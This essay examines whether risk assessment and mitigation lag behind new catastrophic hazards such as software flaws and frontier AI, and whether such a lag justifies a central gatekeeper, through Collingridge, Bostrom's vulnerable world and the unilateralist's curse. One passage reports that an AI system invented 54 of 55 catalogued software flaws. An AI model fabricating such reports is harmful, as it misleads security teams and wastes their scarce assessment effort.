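# Can Risk Assessment Keep Pace with Catastrophic Threats, and Does a Lag Justify Central Gatekeeping?

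## What does it mean for risk assessment to fall behind?

Risk assessment means finding out how a technology could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and how bad it would be. Governments, companies, universities and independent testers all do some of it, for everything from bridges to medicines. Assessing risks and acting on the results both take time, and people keep inventing things in the meantime. If they create new ways to cause a catastrophe faster than anyone can examine or fix them, some dangerous technology will reach the public before anybody understands it. One possible response is to put a single body in charge of what people may build, release or use. Scholars of law and technology have argued over versions of this problem for more than forty years, and rapid progress in artificial intelligence has revived the argument.

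### Hazards, assessors and repairs

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster-risk office, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The *threat surface* is the set of technological hazards, meaning all the ways existing technology could cause serious harm, through use or failure. *Assessment capacity* is how many new hazards people and institutions can competently examine in a given time. *Mitigation capacity* is how many known hazards they can repair, block or prepare for in that time. An *assessment lag* occurs when hazards arrive faster than people assess or mitigate them.

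The threat surface is a stock of hazards, while the capacities to assess and repair them are rates, so whether either capacity lags depends on how fast hazards reach it. Suppose λ new hazards arrive each year, assessors can examine α of them, and repairers can fix μ. If λ is larger than α, the backlog of unexamined hazards grows by λ − α every year. If assessors confirm hazards faster than μ, the backlog of confirmed but unrepaired hazards grows too. Hiring more assessors can therefore fix the shortage of assessment while making the shortage of repairs worse.

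Software gives the clearest example because its flaws are counted. The threat surface includes every flaw an attacker could use to break into a computer system. Researchers and companies report flaws to a public catalogue, which gives each a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then adds details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. The number of flaws it can process this way is one measure of assessment capacity. Mitigation capacity is the number of flaws for which programmers can write patches and users can install them. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw.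 Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

For chemicals, the threat surface includes the ways a new industrial solvent might poison the workers who handle it or the people who drink from a river downstream. Assessment capacity is the number of substances that toxicology laboratories can test in a year. Mitigation capacity is the number of harmful substances that manufacturers can replace or water companies can filter out. A lag exists if manufacturers bring substances to market faster than laboratories test them, or if test results accumulate and nobody acts on them.

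With AI, the threat surface includes the help a model could give to someone planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen, and the damage it could do by failing inside a hospital or a power grid. Assessment capacity is how many models, and how many uses of each, testers can examine properly. Mitigation capacity is how many of the dangers they find developers can train away, filter or contain. Assessment and mitigation capacity can differ a good deal. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reviewed the public record of 24 countries. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for picking up signals of risk, fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth had them for mitigation and control over deployment. Detecting risks therefore seems easier than testing for them or mitigating them, although the figures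 cover only whether arrangements exist, not how much work gets done through them.

### Why a count of hazards misleads

Measuring a lag in risk assessment takes more than counting threats. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. It argues that before security teams can set priorities, they also need to know which flaws attackers are using, which machines are exposed, and what a break-in would cost the business.

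A count of unexamined hazards can badly misrepresent the danger. Suppose an office has 10,000 unexamined flaws on its list, of which 9,999 would each cause $1,000 of damage, about $10 million in total, and one would cause $1 billion. If the office examined half the list at random, it would have an even chance of missing 99% of the danger, whereas examining only the $1 billion flaw would deal with nearly all of it. The quantity to watch is therefore the total expected harm from unexamined hazards, which is the probability *p* that each hazard comes about times the harm *h* it would do, summed over all of them.

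Real hazards may be about this lopsided. Stauffer and colleagues started from a United Nations list of 302 hazards and surveyed experts about which could escalate into a global catastrophe, usually defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. (COVID-19 killed roughly a thousandth.) They singled out ten, including pandemics, nuclear weapons and war between states. None of the 25 chemical hazards made the ten. The exact number deserves little weight, since the ten were those on which the 254 respondents agreed most, and opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. The list also left out AI and climate change, which respondents had to raise themselves. Any such count also depends on how the compilers divide hazards into entries, since "deadly pandemics" and "harmful algal blooms" each count as one.

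Counts can also include flaws that do not exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog traced 55 catalogued flaws to one online source and found that an AI system had invented 54 of them. One of the 55 had still received the maximum severity score of 10. Invented flaws add nothing to the threat surface, but they use up assessment capacity because somebody has to spend time finding out that they are invented.

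A backlog can still be dangerous, because nobody can know that the unexamined hazards are minor without looking at them at least briefly. NIST now sorts flaws before analysing them, prioritising those with the greatest potential for widespread impact, and concedes that its criteria may miss some dangerous ones. This approach works when severity correlates with something easy to check, such as how many important systems run the software. The World Internet Conference proposes sorting AI risks by urgency (harm already happening, speed of spread, time left to intervene) and by consequences (reach, duration, reversibility), with testing before deployment for risks that score high on both. It sets no thresholds for either, so the sorting still depends on judgement about hazards that people may barely understand.

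### The pacing problem

Lawyers have long complained that law and regulation move more slowly than technology, which is known as the *pacing problem*. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), which grew out of a project at Arizona State University, uses that name. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) credits the idea to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert and to the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who wrote about it in 2007. In the introduction to the 2011 volume, Andrew Askland explains that legislators base a rule on the technology as it exists when they draft it, and the technology then changes so that the rule's concepts fit it less well.

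Some AI rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer, which a training threshold does not measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a general mismatch, in which the best systems improve from month to month while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

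Law is slow partly by design, since legislatures are supposed to deliberate. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists other reasons: developers know more about their products than governments do, they can pay higher salaries and so attract the people who might have overseen them, and interest groups lobby to keep rules that suit them. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) adds that the risk of an AI system changes with its use. A customer-service chatbot may be fairly harmless until somebody uses it for mental health advice, and a rule that classified it by its original purpose would then have it in the wrong category.

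A pacing problem and an assessment lag often occur together, but either can occur alone. NIST was already responsible for analysing software flaws and needed no new law to do so, but it lacked the capacity. Conversely, scientists can understand a hazard well while no agency has the authority to act on it. More money for testers would help in the first case but do very little in the second.

### The Collingridge dilemma

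Even a fast legislature with plenty of good assessors would face a timing problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known wording of it: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

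*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) presents the argument as a formal dilemma. One can try to control a technology early, by predicting its effects, or late, by reacting to them. Early control fails because the predictions are unreliable, and late control fails because the technology has become entrenched, meaning that other technologies depend on it and many of them would have to change with it. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with leaded petrol or air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but by then whole economies depended on cars.

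Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better were doomed, and advised preferring *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little cost. Croy objects that this still depends on prediction. Corrigibility costs money, and nobody can say how much of it is worth buying without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out the price of monitoring for it either. Croy argues instead that prediction comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol one, and for most technologies, what people can predict falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

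This seems right, and it makes the dilemma much less severe for ordinary technologies. Catastrophic ones are harder because Collingridge's remedy requires mistakes that are easy to undo, and a catastrophe cannot be undone. The remedy therefore fails where the stakes are highest, unless the early failures happen to be small. How much prediction is possible also varies by field. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that risk management has gone better where people already understood the mechanism of harm, even if the technology was new, and worse where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI looks much more like the second kind. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that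 wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime.

### Assessing, deciding and enforcing

Whether central control is the right remedy for these problems depends on which powers the central body would hold. There are at least three: assessing how hazardous something is, deciding whether it may be released, and enforcing that decision by inspecting, fining, seizing or switching off. Each power can be held by one body or by many, and centralizing one does not require centralizing the others.

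Oversight of American software is partly centralised. NIST runs a single national database, but the organisations that submit flaws often score them too, and in April 2026 NIST stopped routinely adding its own score. Neither NIST nor the submitters can stop a company from selling a program. The European Union's AI Act, as Currie and colleagues summarise it, sets the categories and penalties centrally but spreads out the assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before the systems reach the market, in some cases through independent certifiers known as notified bodies. National drug regulators commonly hold all three powers.

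Power can also shift without a change in the law. If hospitals refuse to buy software that a laboratory has not approved, that laboratory decides what hospitals use, whatever its legal status. A *gatekeeper* is therefore best defined as a body whose approval a product needs, by law or in practice, before anyone releases or uses it. *Central gatekeeping* means that one such body, or a few acting together, holds that power for a whole field. Under *decentralised oversight*, many independent bodies assess, approve, report or defend, and none decides for the whole field.

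A gatekeeper approves products before release, while a body with the power of recall allows their release and withdraws them later if they prove dangerous. Approval depends on predicting a technology's effects, and recall depends on being able to change a technology already in use, so each faces one half of Collingridge's dilemma. When assessors fall behind, prior approval delays products, including good ones, and people go without their benefits, whereas recall leaves unchecked products in use.

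Recall also requires that the maker can get the product back, as a carmaker can with its cars. The developer of an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot retrieve the copies. Bengio and colleagues note that even when a developer keeps control, repairs after deployment disrupt the many services that have come to depend on the model.

### Does a lag lead to central control, and should it?

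Saying that an assessment lag "leads to" central gatekeeping could mean two things. The *descriptive claim* is that when hazards develop faster than people can assess them, decisions about release become concentrated in one body. The *prescriptive claim* is that one body should then make those decisions, because the alternatives are worse. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. People usually cite it in support of the prescriptive claim.

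The descriptive claim that a lag leads to centralisation is easily confused with the prescriptive claim that a lag justifies it, but the two need different evidence. Support for the descriptive claim would come from cases in which centralisation followed a lag and happened because of it, rather than because of a scandal, a war or an established firm's wish to keep out rivals. Cases in which a lag lasted for decades and no central body appeared would count against it. Support for the prescriptive claim would have to show that a central body would catch more of the severe hazards than many separate bodies or better defences would, and weigh that benefit against the delay, error and abuse it would cause. A person could accept either claim and reject the other, for example by thinking central control nearly inevitable but undesirable.

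The same fact can affect the descriptive and prescriptive claims differently. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) points out that central institutions take a long time to set up and that technological change may outpace them while they form. A few years without a central body are therefore weak evidence for the descriptive claim, since one may still be on its way. The slow setup also counts against the prescriptive claim, because a body designed to cure a lag might already be behind when it starts work.

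## Why would a lag in assessment call for one central gatekeeper?

The argument that a lag in assessment justifies central gatekeeping has four premises:

1. New hazards appear faster than people can assess or repair them.
2. Some of the hazards that nobody has assessed are catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Somebody must therefore stop those hazards before release, because afterwards it is too late.
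4. Only a central body can do that.

If all four are true, a central body should decide what people may release. Writers on AI seldom set out the whole argument, but many defend parts of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable AI systems to the pace of technological change. On irreversibility, Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if a developer released a catastrophically dangerous model, and might not know when they had passed the point of no return. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) think people must learn to refuse releases because models are approaching the risk thresholds AI companies set for themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants an approval process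 like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, according to Shibu (2026) in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

The case for a central gatekeeper depends most on the premise that only a central body can stop a product's release. Someone who accepts the other three premises has reason to want products checked before release, but a dozen independent laboratories could do the checking, each with the power to withhold a certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes licences for high-risk AI, argues that audits and benchmarks "generate information, but they do not generate authority". That is a good reason to give someone the power to refuse approval, but it leaves open whether one body or many should have that power.

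Showing that a hazard is catastrophic also does not show that it must be stopped before release, because defences might catch up later. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on restricting AI models may draw money away from such defences.

A lag makes prior approval more valuable, since more dangerous products would otherwise slip through, and also more expensive, since harmless products wait longer.

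### A queue that outgrows its assessors

To illustrate how a lag grows with invented numbers, suppose that 100 new hazards appear this month (month 0), that the monthly number of new hazards grows by 5% a month, and that assessors can examine 120 a month. In month *n* there are 100 × 1.05ⁿ new hazards, so there are 116 in month 3 and 122 in month 4, when new hazards first exceed capacity. The backlog is about 260 hazards, or two months' work, by the end of month 12, and about 1,820, or fifteen months' work, by the end of month 24.

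If assessors doubled their capacity to 240 at the start, arrivals would still pass it in month 18. Each further doubling would add another 14 months, because arrivals growing at 5% a month double in that time. Slower growth would make the delay longer. Software flaws submitted to the American database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, which is only about 2% a month, and at that rate each doubling of capacity would add more than two and a half years. Capacity can also grow. If it started at 120 and rose by 3% a month, arrivals growing at 5% would pass it in month 10, but if it also rose by 5%, they never would. A lag is therefore inevitable only if hazards keep growing faster than capacity.

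There are four ways to respond to such a queue. One is to add capacity through training, hiring or automation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) favours a version of this for AI, in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build up their own capacity. Another is to reduce arrivals. Research funders can decline to pay for dangerous work, and courts can discourage careless projects by making developers pay for the harm they cause. If growth in the example fell from 5% to 2% a month, arrivals would not pass the original capacity until month 10.

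Triage, or examining the worst-looking hazards first, does better than either if it works. If a quick look that takes almost no effort could reliably pick out the most dangerous tenth, assessors who examined only that tenth could keep up until month 51 with no extra staff. The backlog would be enormous, but it would contain only minor hazards. In practice, the quick look may miss a dangerous hazard, as NIST concedes its own criteria may.

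The remaining response is to hold every product until somebody has assessed it. This does not shorten the queue, because the 1,820 unexamined hazards of month 24 would still be waiting, though outside the market, and a developer who applied that month would wait more than a year for an answer. Holding is the only one of the four responses that requires a gatekeeper, since somebody must have the power to refuse a product, but it does not require a single gatekeeper. Ten bodies that each examined 12 products a month would get through the queue at the same speed, provided that a developer refused by one could not apply to another.

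A gatekeeper can also hold back only some products. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes basing restrictions on how irreversible a release is and how much risk has been demonstrated. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off, so that kind of access could face a lower bar than an open-weight release. For biological weapons, the post proposes starting with monitoring of physical steps, such as ordering synthetic DNA, because this works whichever model an attacker uses.

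### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most influential case that some technologies are too dangerous for the world as it is now governed. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

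Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a bomb. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed right. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would soon have been destroying cities.

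Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That death toll would be more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population.

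The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, with many acting largely from self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

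Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the devastation comes about.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A destructive technology is so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough | Easy nukes |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | Nuclear arsenals that reward whoever strikes first |
| Type 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
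| Type 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

Only Type 0 is strictly a failure of assessment. Bostrom cites a real miscalculation to show that such a failure is possible. Scientists expected the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. It was fortunate that the error was in this calculation and not in the one physicists had made twelve years earlier, which correctly found that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

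In the other three types, people may understand the danger well. Szilard sees the problem with easy nukes at once but has no way to stop it. Bostrom accordingly calls risk assessment a weak strategy, which lowers the risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. His hypothesis therefore supports the premise that some hazards are catastrophic and irreversible, but it does not depend on a lag in assessment, since the world could be vulnerable even if its assessors had no backlog.

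He considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. The first is to restrict technological development. Stopping it altogether would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls *differential technological development*. The second is to change people's motives, which he thinks would achieve little against Type 1. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many ill-intentioned people it would take to cause devastation, so halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

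That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. Bostrom illustrates policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with states that refused to police their citizens or were tempted to strike first. He thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

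Neither of these is a gatekeeper. An approval agency would have been useless against easy nukes, because people already had glass, metal and batteries at home. In the paper, Bostrom comes closest to central gatekeeping when he suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. He presents this as partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

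People who cite the paper in favour of central control often leave out its caveats. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he says almost nothing about the risk of abuse because he thinks readers already know of it. He would start with partial measures, such as tracking laboratory materials and checking the backgrounds of staff. But he argues against leaving everything else until later, because surveillance systems and treaties take years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning.

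### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post that is also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance without also looking for new dangers in it. He adds that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with germs, planes, computers and so on, but that he has never seen a data series showing such a trend. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for one. Sandberg found that weapons had become vastly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that lethality per dollar was about the same for an assault rifle as for a nuclear weapon, and that the heavier weapons required large support teams. (A commenter on the post pointed out that thieves do not pay construction costs.)

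The missing trend is good evidence against the view that the danger from small groups has been rising steadily. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose black ball would be a sudden break from the past. Hanson has another objection that applies here too. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and policies designed for very unlikely extremes may go wrong in the same way, because people can also imagine unlikely extremes in which a powerful government causes the disaster. He suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

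The physicist Michael Nielsen is more sympathetic. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which people are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He thinks most enthusiasts for technology assume the friendly version without ever having argued for it. The disagreement depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple instructions for causing a catastrophe cheaply. Nielsen does not claim to know, but he gives the low price of energy as a reason for unease. He estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Nuclear weapons are expensive because the known ways of making them are hard, and he does not rule out that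 someone will find an easier one.

Nielsen also points out that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, since it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would refute the friendly version, but it would not show that such a discovery had been nearly inevitable. He argues that a technology is not dangerous or safe in itself. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire engines and flame-retardant materials, and whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends on people's existing immunity. This complicates any gatekeeper's job, because a correct verdict can become wrong as other technologies change. Assessors would have to re-examine products they had already approved, and their queue would grow even faster.

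If the world turns out to be vulnerable, Nielsen would look for a form of surveillance that could detect catastrophic plans and still come with very strong guarantees of people's freedoms. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build one.

In a later comment, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković disputes Bostrom's low opinion of assessment. He argues that the urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is. Technologies develop in traceable steps from earlier ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards dangerous capabilities and steer away from them. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who knows which of the thousands of parts are likely to have failed when the owner can't tell. He also wants research into who joins the apocalyptic residual and why. He suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises people, and if so, heavy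 surveillance could create more of the people it was meant to catch.

Ćirković accepts that his map could count as a form of risk assessment, which Bostrom had already mentioned. Even so, the map would make triage far more effective, and the queue example suggests how much that could help. But a reliable guide to the world's most dangerous undiscovered technologies would also help anyone who wanted to build one, a drawback Ćirković does not discuss.

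### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people who want to do terrible things, but another argument for central control applies even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too high. If each person acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

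In the paper's model, the step has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error. If *V* is negative, each person has some probability *p* of wrongly judging it positive. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows. If ten people each have a 5% chance of error, that probability is about 40%.

Any rule that stops lone actors from deciding for everyone removes the curse, but some of these rules work much better than others. The table uses the same ten people and 5% chance of error, and also counts the opposite mistake of blocking a step that would have been good.

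| Rule | A harmful step goes ahead | A good step gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten can act | 40% | Almost never |
| One person decides for all | 5% | 5% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 3 in a million | 6 in 100,000 |
| Any one of the ten can veto | Almost never | 40% |

A single decider is much better than a free-for-all, but a majority vote makes the harmful mistake about 18,000 times less often than a single decider. The paper reaches a similar ranking. It includes a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person decides. This rule removes much of the loss but offers no protection against that person's errors, while a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. The curse is therefore a strong argument for deciding together but only a weak one for having a single decider. It also doesn't favour adding gatekeepers without limit. If each of ten bodies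 has a veto, the curse works in reverse, because one body's error is enough to block a good product.

All these figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would be wrong together, and every rule would fail 5% of the time. Even if a shared mistake misled everyone in just one case out of a hundred, the majority would let a harmful step through at least 1% of the time, rather than three times in a million. The deciders' sources of information may therefore matter more than their number.

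A vote also achieves nothing if the losing side ignores it. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine five countries able to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere, one of which wants to take part in a vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Someone must be able to enforce a collective decision, and this is perhaps the strongest argument for centralisation that the curse supports. National law does not fully solve the problem. If every scientist obeys their own government, the curse applies to governments instead of scientists, and the most optimistic country decides for the world.

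The result also depends on people acting naively on their own estimates. A more careful person would reason that their choice matters only if everybody else has held back, in which case the others have probably seen something worrying. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out what happens when everyone reasons like this. In one example, 15 researchers are deciding whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper, and each one's impression of it is right 75% of the time. A researcher with a favourable impression should then publish only about 15% of the time. The post's formulas imply that this reduces the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper from 99% to about 43%, but also suppresses about 18% of the good ones. A majority vote would let a harmful paper through less than 2% of the time, so careful reasoning by individuals helps a good deal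 but is still much worse than deciding together.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history might have gone worse if people had always deferred to the group, since much of what now counts as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. The first paper replies that the successes of mavericks may simply be more memorable than their failures. A stronger answer for catastrophic technologies is that civilisation survived every unilateral act in the historical record, so the record provides little evidence about acts that civilisation would not survive.

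Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that society already manages the curse in many fields. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Armstrong expects the curse to be worst where no such checks exist, namely with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. A lag in assessment would also be most dangerous in these areas, so the curse is a reason to restrain lone actors there, even if society manages it elsewhere.

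### Expertise, secrecy and competition

Four further arguments favour a central body over many separate ones. The simplest is that competent assessors are scarce and do more good together. If ten laboratories each have their own queue, some assessors will sit idle while others fall behind, and no laboratory may be able to afford a specialist in every field. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines how a government might run a single project to build highly capable AI, suggests that private companies may be unable to keep very powerful systems safe and secure. It also warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Laboratories could, however, share a queue or a pool of specialists without sharing a power of veto. And experts who work in one building, read the same reports and answer to the same director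 tend to make the same mistakes, which removes the independence that made the majority vote reliable.

Secret information is harder for a scattered system to use. An intelligence agency may know that a terrorist group is looking for a particular pathogen but will not tell thirty private certifiers. In Bostrom's story about easy nukes, the government cannot explain its ban on nuclear physics without revealing the secret of the bomb. But a body that decides on secret evidence can be wrong for years without outsiders noticing, and it can disguise a favour to an ally as a security decision. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* published the workings of the hydrogen bomb partly because its staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes some protection for AI controls: tamper-evident records of every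 decision, independent audits, and rules that expire unless somebody renews them. Auditors with security clearance could presumably read the secret evidence too, so secrecy would be an argument for a small circle of trusted assessors but not for a single unchecked one.

A central body might also keep dangerous findings from spreading. The formula behind the unilateralist's curse applies to leaks too. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year (another invented figure), the chance of a leak that year is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. A small central body therefore keeps secrets better than a large network. But it cannot stop other people from making the same discovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and decided to tell nobody, but other scientists were already doing similar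 experiments. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but Bostrom's paper estimates that without them it would have taken only a year or two longer. Secrecy also keeps a finding from people who could work on a defence against it. It seems most worthwhile when a defence is nearly ready and a short delay is enough.

The best argument for a central gatekeeper is that competition discourages caution. A company that spends six months on safety tests may lose its market to one that spends six days, so companies have a reason to cut corners even if they would all prefer to be careful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes this argument about AI developers, who keep the profits of moving fast while the public bears much of the harm. Better assessment would not solve the problem. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists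 had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study would settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might well have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

The pressure goes away only if every competitor faces the same rule. A single gatekeeper can ensure that within its own territory, and so can many inspectors who all apply one standard. But if developers can choose their inspector, an inspector may attract business by being lenient. Somebody then has to supervise the inspectors, which is a reason to centralise the standard and its enforcement, though not the assessment of each product. Neither arrangement binds competitors abroad, so a national gatekeeper that delays its own country's companies may let another country's companies take the lead, unless the two governments agree on a common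 rule.

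## Are assessment and repair falling behind in software security?

Software security is a good place to test whether hazards appear faster than people can assess or repair them, because counts exist for most of the stages between finding a flaw and fixing it. There is a lag, and it grew a great deal in 2026. Where the lag occurs matters for the argument about gatekeepers, because a body that approves or refuses releases can help with only some kinds of delay.

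### From discovery to installation

A flaw normally starts as a programmer's mistake that nobody notices, and years may pass before somebody finds it. An honest finder then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who may be a company's staff or a few volunteers. Several groups do the rest of the work.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Independent researchers, companies' own security teams, criminals, and increasingly AI systems |
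| Checking that the flaw is real | The maintainers, sometimes with help from a security firm |
| Assigning a CVE number | Any of several hundred authorised organisations, many of them software makers |
| Writing a patch | The maintainers |
| Scoring and listing affected products | The organisation that assigned the number, and NIST for some flaws |
| Installing the patch | Everyone who runs the software |

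The steps do not always come in this order. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic on its own search for flaws, describes a convention that finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Many flaws therefore become public only once a patch exists, so NIST's backlog does little to delay the writing of patches. The backlog mostly affects administrators who use severity scores and product lists to decide which patches to install first. Because of the convention, the public catalogue also runs weeks or months behind what finders know.

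### What the yearly count measures

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws catalogued in 2026 by 13 November, and that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, had predicted about 43,757 for 2026. By the end of April the count was running 46% ahead of that forecast, and Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) raised the prediction to 65,632, which was also far too low.

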